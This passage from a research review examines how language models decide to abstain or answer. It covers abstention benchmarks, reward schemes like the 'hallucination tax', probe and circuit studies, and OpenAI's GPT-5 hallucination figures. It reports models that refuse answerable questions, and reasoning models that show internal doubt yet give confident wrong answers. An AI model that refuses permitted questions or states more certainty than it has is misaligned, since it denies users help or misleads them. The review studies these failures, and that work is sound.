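| 0.6 | no | 4% |
| 0.75 | no | 1% |
| 0.9 | yes | 0% |

The trained model answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should have made it answer more. Only 3.3% of the training questions at 0.9 had an answer as their target, so the model may have learned little more than to refuse at that threshold. A second version, trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did much better. Its coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and only 0.1% of the questions broke the condition across thresholds. This was a single training run with 50% more examples, so the improvement could come from the extra training as well as the extra thresholds.

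Both versions still depended heavily on wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions answered at 0.75 from 1% to about 93% in the first version, and the second also went back to answering 93%. Yet asking for a short reply changes neither the stakes nor the chance of being right.

Moon also tested whether the first version had learned what it knows or which questions are difficult in general. A copy trained on another model's confidence chose which questions to refuse just as well, so Moon describes the result as a sense of difficulty rather than self-knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B did choose better when trained on its own labels than on another model's, by about two points per 100 questions on the penalty scale, but this comes from one run on 500 questions.

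## Does a learned habit of abstaining carry over to other kinds of question?

Moon's fine-tuned model seemed to have learned which questions are hard in general, rather than which ones it could answer itself. Testing a trained model on unfamiliar questions helps narrow down what it has learned. If it learned to abstain based on its own uncertainty, it should abstain sensibly on new subjects and in new formats, but if it only learned to refuse questions about minor footballers, it has no basis for deciding which chemistry questions to refuse.

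Good results on new questions rule out only cues specific to the training questions. A model could still refuse whenever it sees a rare name, without checking whether it remembers the fact, because rare names make questions hard in almost any factual dataset. Poor results aren't conclusive either, because a model may still rank its answers usefully but apply the wrong cut-off for abstaining. This happened when Moon calibrated a confidence estimate on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA.

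### Questions nobody can answer

Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram for a dog, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The question is unanswerable as it stands, so every model should ask for the weight, whatever it has learned. If the owner asks for a stranger's birthday instead, the right reply depends on whether the model has learned the date, and the answer is unknown for a model that hasn't.

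A model can spot an unanswerable question by reading it carefully, and a second model could do this for it, so doing it well is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model might also judge very well which birthdays it remembers and still fail to notice that a question leaves out a weight needed to answer it.

Much of the research on abstention uses unanswerable questions. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, covering six reasons to abstain:

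| Type | Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | nobody has an agreed answer | an unsolved scientific problem |
| False premise | the question assumes something untrue | whether winged leopards fly faster than birds |
| Stale | the answer may have changed since training | a recent event |
| Subjective | the answer depends on the person | a moral dilemma |
| Underspecified context | the background lacks a needed detail | a math problem without its figures |
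| Underspecified intent | the request itself is unclear | a question that doesn't say which country it means |

They count caveats, requests for clarification and corrections as abstentions. A model that replies "leopards don't have wings" has therefore abstained, even though its reply is specific and true.

The stale questions come closest to testing what a model doesn't know. Kirichenko and colleagues used questions whose answers changed between October and December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Models that were more accurate on the other questions in this set tended to abstain less on the stale ones. But the wording of a question often shows that it is about current events, so even here a model could abstain without checking whether it knows the answer.

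### Larger models and reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows average accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
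| Llama 3.3 70B after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Making the Llama 3.1 models fifty times larger barely changed how often they abstained. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 20 percentage points in one model and 28 in the other; the paper's headline figure of 24% is the average of these two drops, in percentage points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained nearly as often as GPT-4o, so not all reasoning models have this problem, though these two aren't the same model before and after reasoning training. Newer models may abstain at quite different rates.

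Rewarding accuracy reduced abstention only slightly in this study. The open Tülu 3 models have public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Between those checkpoints, abstention fell from 53% to 51% in the 8B model and from 67% to 66% in the 70B model.

At least some failures to abstain come from models not acting on information they have, as the incentive explanation would predict. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question and then gave a definite final answer anyway. They also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in unnecessary abstentions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved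 but fail to abstain. These results count against Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that models have a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty.

### The hallucination tax

A direct test of that explanation is to reward a model only for right answers and see what happens to its refusals. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this with four small models and about 40,000 competition math problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

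All four models refused fewer unanswerable questions after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable math word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three test sets, eight of the twelve refusal rates were 1% or less after training. Shi and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax". The instruction to admit ignorance was still in the prompt, but the reward gave the models no reason to follow it.

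They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which another model, o3-mini, had made by, for example, deleting a key figure. Refusing to answer one of these problems earned 1 point. On ordinary problems, only a right answer earned a point, so a refusal scored the same as a mistake.

This reward is less about self-knowledge than it seems. Let *u* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and *p* the chance that the model would solve it if it has an answer. Answering then earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average and refusing earns *u*, so refusing pays when

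*u*/(1 − *u*) > *p*.

A model that is sure a problem has an answer should always guess, however poor its chances. If it knows only that 10% of problems are unanswerable, it should refuse when its chance of solving the problem is below about 11%. The reward thus mainly encourages the model to detect unanswerable problems, and encourages it to refuse because of doubts about its own ability only when it is very likely to fail.

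The table shows refusal rates on unanswerable math word problems and on SelfAware, a set of factual questions that includes 1,032 unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | Math, accuracy only | Math, 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, accuracy only | SelfAware, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
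| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

For three of the models, the habit clearly carried over from math to factual questions. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models recognize the limits of their own knowledge instead of following surface cues. But the factual questions they used were only the unanswerable ones from SelfAware. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to everything except math would score 100% on these, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% doesn't rule out that it learned to do this. Even if the model did answer ordinary factual questions, noticing that nobody knows where aliens live is different from noticing a gap in its own memory.

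The two instruction-tuned models learned to refuse quickly, often within 50 training steps. This suggests that they could already recognize many defective problems and only needed to be rewarded for refusing them. Accuracy on answerable math usually fell by five points or less, though the Qwen models lost seven to ten points on a set of 40 competition problems. Shi and colleagues don't report how much of these losses came from new refusals and how much from new mistakes.

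### Abstain-R1

A result like this is much easier to interpret if the study also counts refusals on answerable questions. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this on two of the three tests in *Abstain-R1*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,600 written examples based on datasets from AbstentionBench. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the math problems from the hallucination tax study, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

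On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also correctly explained what was missing. On an answerable problem, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. "I don't know" therefore scores below a wrong answer on answerable problems, the opposite of the ternary reward. Even a model that correctly predicts it will fail on such a problem scores higher by guessing.

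Of the three tests in the table, Abstain-Test draws mostly on the same datasets as the written examples. The other two, Abstain-QA and SelfAware, didn't appear in training. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published shares.

| Result, before → after training | Abstain-Test | Abstain-QA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, refused | 9.4% → 68.1% | 30.0% → 40.1% | 82.3% → 91.4% |
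| Answerable, refused | 18.8% → 20.4% | 15.3% → 16.8% | not reported |
| Answerable, right | 48.8% → 57.2% | 52.9% → 53.3% | not reported |
| Answerable, wrong | 32.4% → 22.4% | 31.8% → 29.9% | not reported |

The gain was almost 59 points on familiar kinds of question but only nine or ten on the unseen tests. On SelfAware, the model had little room to improve because it already refused 82% of the unanswerable questions before the training.

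The multiple-choice questions in Abstain-QA provide the better evidence of transfer. The number of answers the model gave to unanswerable questions fell by 14%, while the number it gave to answerable ones fell by 2%. If the model had been withholding answers at random, both would have fallen by the same proportion. It had therefore learned something about unanswerable questions that applied outside its training.

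The model learned much less about its own mistakes. On Abstain-QA's answerable questions, the risk fell only from about 38% to 36%, so the model hardly changed how it handled questions whose answers it merely didn't know. This is unsurprising, because the reward punished it for admitting such ignorance.

Abstain-R1's false refusals also lost more right answers than the comparison with the untrained model suggests. Liang and colleagues trained another copy without unanswerable examples. It refused only 0.5% of Abstain-Test's answerable questions and got 67.5% right, while Abstain-R1 refused 20.4% and got 57.2% right. If the two copies were otherwise equally good at answering, about 48% of Abstain-R1's additional refusals replaced wrong answers and the rest replaced right ones. Random refusals would have replaced wrong answers 32% of the time, so Abstain-R1 was somewhat better than chance at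 refusing questions it would have got wrong.

Without the penalty for refusing answerable questions, the model refused 82.4% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test and 36.2% of the answerable ones. This version would have scored higher than the final model on a test that contained only unanswerable questions.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

Retraining a model after changing a few of its examples shows more directly what fine-tuning teaches. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four small open models with 64,000 pairs of instructions and replies. It used influence functions to estimate how a model's tendency to abstain on 300 separate questions would change if one training example counted slightly more. Most of these questions had no known answer or a false premise.

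They ranked the examples by this estimate and took 1,600 from each end, or 2.5% of the training set. One example predicted to encourage abstention pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal to give one. One predicted to discourage it pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

Deleting such examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing their replies with stock abstentions and retraining the model worked much better. The table gives results for OLMo2-7B. The figures for answerable questions are approximations calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy.

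| Replies replaced | Unanswerable, refused | Answerable, refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 11% |
| 1,600 at random | 50% | 15% |
| 1,600 predicted to encourage abstention | 60% | 20% |
| 1,600 predicted to discourage abstention | 63% | 24% |

The most effective change more than doubled the false refusals. With it, the model answered about 31% fewer unanswerable questions and 15% fewer answerable ones. This is more selective than withholding answers at random, but much less selective than Abstain-R1 was on Abstain-QA.

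Luo and colleagues wrote the stock sentences to suit any question and chose the examples without checking whether the model knew the answers. The new replies were therefore not designed to reflect what the model knew, but abstention on unanswerable questions still rose. Examples ranked using OLMo2-1B also generally worked better than random ones in the other three models, although those models had learned different things. Both results suggest that a model learns from these examples which types of question call for abstention.

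The gains were largest for questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two types Luo and colleagues had used to rank the examples. On questions with missing context, rewriting the selected examples didn't consistently work better than rewriting random ones, and often worked worse. If fine-tuning had taught the model a general habit of checking for doubt, the benefit should have extended to these questions.

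### From one set of facts to another

New questions can test self-knowledge only if the model knows the answers to some of them and not to others. Two of the training experiments described earlier meet this condition. An and Xu trained models on Pararel, TruthRL trained them on CRAG, and both also tested their models on other sets of factual questions.

In An and Xu's experiment, R-Tuning was the best method on Pararel but did little better on TriviaQA than refusing half the questions at random. The tuned model had apparently learned cues that worked mainly on Pararel, though worse answers on TriviaQA could also have lowered its score.

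FiSCoRe, which rewards a model for reporting how well its answers agree, carried over better. Because the starting model got most of the TriviaQA questions right, no number of random refusals could have earned an abstaining score above 48. The model trained with FiSCoRe scored 62, so it must have been more likely to refuse questions that the starting model got wrong.

TruthRL's refusals carried over too. Llama's risk was lower than the prompted model's by 43% on new CRAG questions, 41% on HotpotQA, and about 23% on Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Better answers can't explain most of the drop, since training for accuracy alone didn't lower the average risk.

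Training that rewards a model according to its own answers can improve its refusals on factual questions from other sources. Training on unanswerable problems carries over to other unanswerable questions, but in Abstain-R1 it barely reduced mistakes on answerable ones.

The factual tests still closely resemble the training sets. All of them ask short questions with short answers, so a general sense of which questions are difficult would carry over just as well as self-knowledge would. To separate the two, researchers could again compare a copy trained on the model's own labels with one trained on another model's labels, this time on a new subject and with both copies answering the same share of questions. The copy trained on the model's own labels would keep an advantage only if it had learned self-knowledge.

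## What do internal signals show before and after abstention training?

Researchers can't tell from a model's replies alone whether abstention training gives it new self-knowledge or only teaches it to use what it already had. They can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model reads a question and writes a reply. If a probe, a classifier trained on activations, can predict which answers will be wrong in a model that hasn't had abstention training, that model may already have the information it needs to abstain on those questions.

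### Signals about the model's own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) and also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they knew the answer. Models' judgments of their own answers were fairly well calibrated, but a well-calibrated model can still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested P(True) on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct and got an AUROC of only 0.66.

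Orgad and colleagues did better by fitting probes to the model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. They tried the probes at different points in the text. In a reply such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", a probe works best at "Hartford", the part that makes the answer right or wrong. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Confidence estimator | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
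|---|---|---|
| Average token score over the reply | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question matters most for abstention because it reads the activations before the model has written anything. A model could in principle use the same information to decide whether to answer. Results were similar for nearly all the models and datasets tested, which included the base versions of these two models (the text predictors that developers train into assistants). But the best probe for Llama beat a simple token score by only 0.04, so the activations held little information beyond what the output already showed.

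The probes also failed to generalize between tasks that need different skills, such as recalling facts and judging the sentiment of a film review. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

A probe learns from graded answers, so it may learn which questions are hard for any model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing every such probe with a baseline that uses only features of the prompt. With identical data and code, a Llama model's hidden state added substantial information to this baseline, while a Qwen model's added none on a set of questions about obscure subjects. So an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of a question could reflect a lot of self-knowledge or very little.

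### Known and unknown names

A more specific signal shows whether a model recognizes a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. The unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

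The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat model Google made from it. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially raised the unknown-name feature in the 2B chat model, the model refused almost all of 100 questions. Removing the feature from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The most likely explanation is that chat training connected an existing signal to a new kind of reply, as the incentive explanation requires.

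In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another as it produces a reply. They found a possible mechanism linking the familiarity of a name to whether the model answers. Features that favour declining are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he didn't write, apparently because his familiar name suppressed the default refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper. This is a plausible account of one kind of hallucination, but the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

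The Karpathy example also shows why recognizing a name isn't enough. A model may recognize a footballer but not know his birthday. Ferrando and colleagues made the two groups easier to separate by discarding entities the model knew only a little about, but good abstention is hardest for those entities.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model would answer a question if it carries a signal that it shouldn't. The study used ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no known answer, those in SQuAD 2.0 aren't answered by the accompanying passage, and those in MuSiQue have had a needed document removed.

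A language model gives every possible next token a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and compared scores at the moment before the model starts its reply:

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of a listed token

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

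The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81 across the 30 model-benchmark pairs, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. They also leaned towards abstaining on about 30% of the answerable ones.

Some of these mistakes come from where the cut-off is set. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.875, but it leaned towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable questions and towards answering on fewer than 2% of the unanswerable ones. Moving the cut-off below zero would correct many of these decisions without adding any information.

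To find which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues used its structure. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a sublayer called an MLP, which processes it at each word. The margin is close to a sum of their contributions. The researchers selected 72 to 87 promising components in each model and gave each one an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They then proceeded in three steps:

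1. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, they continued the training while pushing every gate open.
3. From the same starting point, they instead pushed every gate closed.

A component counts as promoting answering if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Together these components form the circuit, which contains 2% to 12% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The components that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe a push towards answering that builds up early and a late correction that is often too weak.

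These names describe the components' roles only loosely. A gate closes when its component raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so a component can count as promoting abstention even if it pushes towards answering every question. When the researchers removed the components that supposedly promote answering, 32% of all decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3% switched the other way. Removing these components reduced the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing random ones, so they clearly help to separate the two kinds of question. The explanation that an early push meets a weak correction is more speculative.

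Strengthening the components that promote abstention, up to threefold, cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third and answers to answerable questions by about 14%. The models withheld answers more selectively than chance, but much of the change came from answering less overall.

A small classifier worked better. It uses the contributions of the circuit's components to determine whether the model should answer. The table gives averages over all models and benchmarks, and its last column is calculated from the others.

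| Decision rule | AUROC | Correct decisions | Answerable, abstained | Unanswerable, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 0.78 | 69.2% | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Classifier on the circuit | 0.86 | 81.4% | 12.7% | 24.5% |

Correct decisions rose by 12.2 percentage points, and about four fifths of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions. The models would answer more questions under this rule, 56% instead of 49%, so the improvement can't come from answering less. Part of the improvement probably comes from a better cut-off, since the researchers tuned the classifier's threshold on labelled questions and left the margin's at zero. But the rise in AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and it means the components hold information that the model loses when it adds them up.

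This information is also available outside the circuit. HaMI, an existing detector that uses a model's full hidden states, averaged 79.2% correct decisions. The classifier's gain over the margin's sign shrank to 6.9 points on two benchmarks it hadn't seen in training.

These results concern unanswerable questions, and Nguyen and colleagues say that their work doesn't address wrong answers to answerable ones. One of their comparisons shows how different the two problems are. Semantic entropy had identified wrong factual answers as well as TruthRL did, but on unanswerable questions its average AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. A model can give the same unsupported answer ten times when the document it needs is missing. The circuit may therefore be weak evidence about whether a model can recognize that it never learned someone's birthday.

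### What training changes

A clean test of abstention training would probe the same model before and after training to see how well its internal signals predict whether its own answers are correct. None of the closest studies does exactly this.

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, which made it answer more questions with false premises instead of abstaining. Probes they had fitted to the original model to separate those questions from answerable ones still worked well on the fine-tuned model, so the training had left the signal largely in place.

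Their second argument is that honesty returned after only 60 steps of training on "I don't know" examples, which seems too quick for the model to have relearned its limits. But their results on five question sets suggest that this training mostly made the model refuse more. The F1 score below combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are for unanswerable questions. The gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The first row is calculated from the published results for each set.

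| Fine-tuned model | F1 | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52 | 31 points |
| Trained on "I don't know" examples | 71 | 33 points |
| Selected neurons restored | 73 | 43 points |

When half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything has an F1 of 67, so a high F1 is weak evidence of self-knowledge. On the false-premise questions, training on "I don't know" examples raised F1 from 57 to 69, but the gap narrowed from 23 to 21 points. So if a model quickly starts refusing again, that isn't evidence that it kept its self-knowledge.

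The bottom row is better evidence. Shi, Wang and colleagues restored selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusted them slightly to fit the rest of the model. This widened the gap by about 12 points without further training, so the model already had much of what it needed to distinguish the two kinds of question.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, come closer to a before-and-after test. They trained three models first to decline questions beyond the models' knowledge, then to decline harmful requests. Their test set pairs questions about invented or unsupported things with similar answerable questions. A new probe for each version of each model separated the two kinds of question with the following accuracy:

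| Model | Before refusal training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.2% | 95.6% |

The signal barely changed, but the test had little chance of showing a change. Accuracy was already close to its maximum, and Son and colleagues kept only question pairs on which all six versions behaved as intended, refusing the unanswerable question and answering its partner. This left no change in behaviour that a change in the signal could explain.

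These probes may also detect the coming refusal instead of the missing knowledge. A probe trained only to separate harmful requests from harmless ones was right about 81% to 86% of the time on the knowledge questions. Shared wording alone probably doesn't explain this, because Son and colleagues matched harmless requests to answerable questions in topic and wording, just as they matched harmful requests to unanswerable ones. The clearest similarity between the two comparisons is that the models refuse one question in each pair and answer the other.

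In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) separate recognition from refusal by using impossible math and code problems that models tend to answer, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models, a single direction in the activations distinguished impossible problems from solvable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.94.

This direction was almost unrelated to the direction for refusing harmful requests. The cosine between them averaged 0.09, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Son and colleagues found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between their two refusal directions. The methods differ, and Du and Hu's average rises to 0.24 without first removing what solvable problems have in common. But the choice of questions probably explains much of the contrast. Son and colleagues compared questions that models refuse with questions they answer, so both of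 their directions include the act of refusing, whereas Du and Hu's direction mostly reflects recognition that never led to a refusal.

Du and Hu also compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the directions for recognition and refusal were nearly unrelated in both. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama pair, the cosine between the directions was almost the same before and after tuning. Recognition and refusal therefore seem to be separate before instruction tuning. Refusal itself changes more with further training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a base model's direction for refusing harmful requests generally couldn't steer its post-trained versions.

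*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, however, suggests that Llama's hidden state predicts the correctness of its answers better than Qwen's does because Llama had more training in calibrated abstention, which encouraged it to develop such a signal. A larger Qwen model, which also rarely refused, had as weak a signal as the small one, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. But Llama and Qwen also differ in many other ways, including their data, so only a comparison within one model could show that abstention training was responsible.

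*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to abstain without using an answer key. The researchers measured the original model's confidence in its answer to each training question, then trained it to say "I'm not sure" where confidence was low and to repeat its own answer elsewhere. According to the paper's subtitle, such signals "hold their own against a labelled dataset for abstention". This training can't teach the model which of its answers are wrong, so if it works about as well as training with an answer key, the key adds little beyond the confidence signal the model already had.

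Training can also strengthen a model's internal tendency to abstain without involving its knowledge. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose between "True", "False" and "Unknown" on reasoning problems. Instruction tuning amplified a late-layer shift towards the third option, and replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" changed how often models chose it by at most 6.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed the option, the models correctly answered 52.5% to 83.4% of the problems they had abstained on. The lower figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so some abstentions may have been justified, but the higher one means some models declined problems they could mostly solve.

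The evidence so far favours the view that post-training makes a model's replies depend on internal signals it already had. But most of this evidence concerns invented names, false premises and impossible problems. None of it measures whether training with a ternary reward makes a model better at detecting its own factual mistakes.

### A test on both checkpoints

Researchers could run the missing experiment on the small open models they already use for abstention training. They would first train a copy of one model, here called the original, with the ternary reward.

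1. Have the original answer a large set of factual questions, without allowing it to abstain, and grade the answers.
2. Record the activations of both models at the end of each question, before either has begun to reply.
3. On half the questions, fit one probe to the original's activations and another to the trained copy's, both predicting whether the original's answer was right.
4. On the other half, test each probe on both models.
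5. Compare the changes in AUROC with the change in refusals, including the share of new refusals that replace wrong answers.

Testing each probe on the other model matters because training can move information without adding any. The table shows four possible results, with invented AUROCs. In all four, the trained copy refuses far more questions than the original.

| Explanation | Original probe, original model | Original probe, trained copy | New probe, trained copy | New probe, original model |
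|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training connected an existing signal to the reply | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Training kept the information but changed its form | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The original probe missed information that was there | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Training strengthened the signal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The incentive explanation predicts the result in the top row. Only the result in the bottom row would suggest a gain in self-knowledge, and it would still need several checks.

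A probe can seem to detect whether a model knows an answer when it only detects that the model is about to refuse. Suppose the original model gets half the questions right, and the trained copy refuses 80% of those the original got wrong and 20% of those it got right. A probe that detects only the copy's upcoming refusals would predict the original's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows how much abstentions can affect such comparisons. In tests limited to wrong answers, a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.64 and beat a simple measure of uncertainty in two of three models. With abstentions included, it beat that measure in all three, by 0.09 to 0.37. Researchers could guard against this by also comparing the original and trained models on only the questions that the trained copy still answers.

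Fine-tuning can also change a model's activations in ways that a probe detects. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that fine-tuning five models on wrong answers made it easier for probes to separate honest from dishonest conditions, raising AUROC by 0.16 to 0.28. According to the paper, this doesn't prove the training strengthened anything related to honesty, because the probes may have detected the effects of the fine-tuning itself.

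Comparing the model with a second copy trained only for accuracy would separate the effects of rewarding abstention from those of practice at answering. This control matters because Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy training can weaken a model's own confidence signals while a refitted probe still works. The researchers would also need the prompt-only baseline, to subtract what can be predicted from the question alone.

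The labels describe the original model's answers, so they can also become outdated if the copy learns or forgets facts. The researchers could identify those cases by forcing the copy to answer every question, then repeat the analysis without them. They could also show both models the original's answer and read the activations at its key words, where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal. This would test how well each model judges the same answer, but it would no longer show what the model could know before replying.

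### Having information and using it

A probe is trained on labeled examples to extract information from a model's activations, so even a perfect probe can't show that the model itself uses that information. When Du and Hu say that a model "knows" a problem is impossible, they mean only that a simple probe can read this from the model's activations, not that the model will act on it.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. When Du and Hu pushed them along their impossibility direction, models became more likely to point out that a problem was invalid. Pushing the other way made them less likely to. In the clearest cases, this changed the behaviour 33 to 52 percentage points more often than pushing in a random direction. But an artificial push shows only that a signal can affect the reply, not that it normally does. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, used pushes about twice as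 large as the model's ordinary activations.

Removing a signal is a better test of whether the model relies on it. In the proposed experiment, researchers could delete the probe's direction from the trained copy and see which questions it still refuses. If the copy then refused questions the original got right at the same rate as questions the original got wrong, while its answers stayed as accurate as before, it must have been using that signal to decide what to refuse. If it still refused mostly questions the original got wrong, it must be relying on something the probe didn't find.

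## What lay behind OpenAI's 2025 claim that GPT-5 hallucinates less?

The before-and-after tests proposed above need a model's internal activations. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without publishing its weights, so outsiders have to judge the company's claims from GPT-5's answers and the scores OpenAI reported.

GPT-5 is a family of models. In ChatGPT, a fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions, and a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking handles harder ones. The fast model replaced GPT-4o, and the reasoning model replaced o3. The reasoning model also has two smaller versions: gpt-5-thinking-mini, which replaced o4-mini, and gpt-5-thinking-nano.

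OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), reported results on prompts typical of ChatGPT's traffic, with web search switched on. Responses from GPT-5's fast model were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's, and the reasoning model's were about 80% less likely than o3's. On public tests of long answers, the reasoning model hallucinated about six times less than o3. According to IEEE Spectrum, OpenAI's team also said at a press briefing that GPT-5 was more likely to admit the limits of its knowledge.

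A month later, Kalai and colleagues explained the incentive argument in a post that included figures relevant to the claim about limits. The figures came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions.

### Refusals in the small models

The post compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The middle row below shows calculated results for o4-mini if it withheld answers at random until it answered as few questions as gpt-5-thinking-mini.

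| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| o4-mini, answers withheld at random | 12% | 36% | 52% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gives about ten more right answers and ten fewer wrong ones than random withholding would produce. If the two models know the same things, about 49 of its 51 additional refusals (96%) replaced wrong answers, compared with the 76% expected by chance. But nobody has shown that they know the same things.

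Comparing one model under different instructions gives better evidence. Kalai and his co-authors tested GPT-5-mini both by default and with an instruction never to abstain. GPT-5-mini appears to be OpenAI's developer name for gpt-5-thinking-mini. When it had to answer, it got about 22% right, close to o4-mini's 24%, so the two models at least have a similar amount of knowledge.

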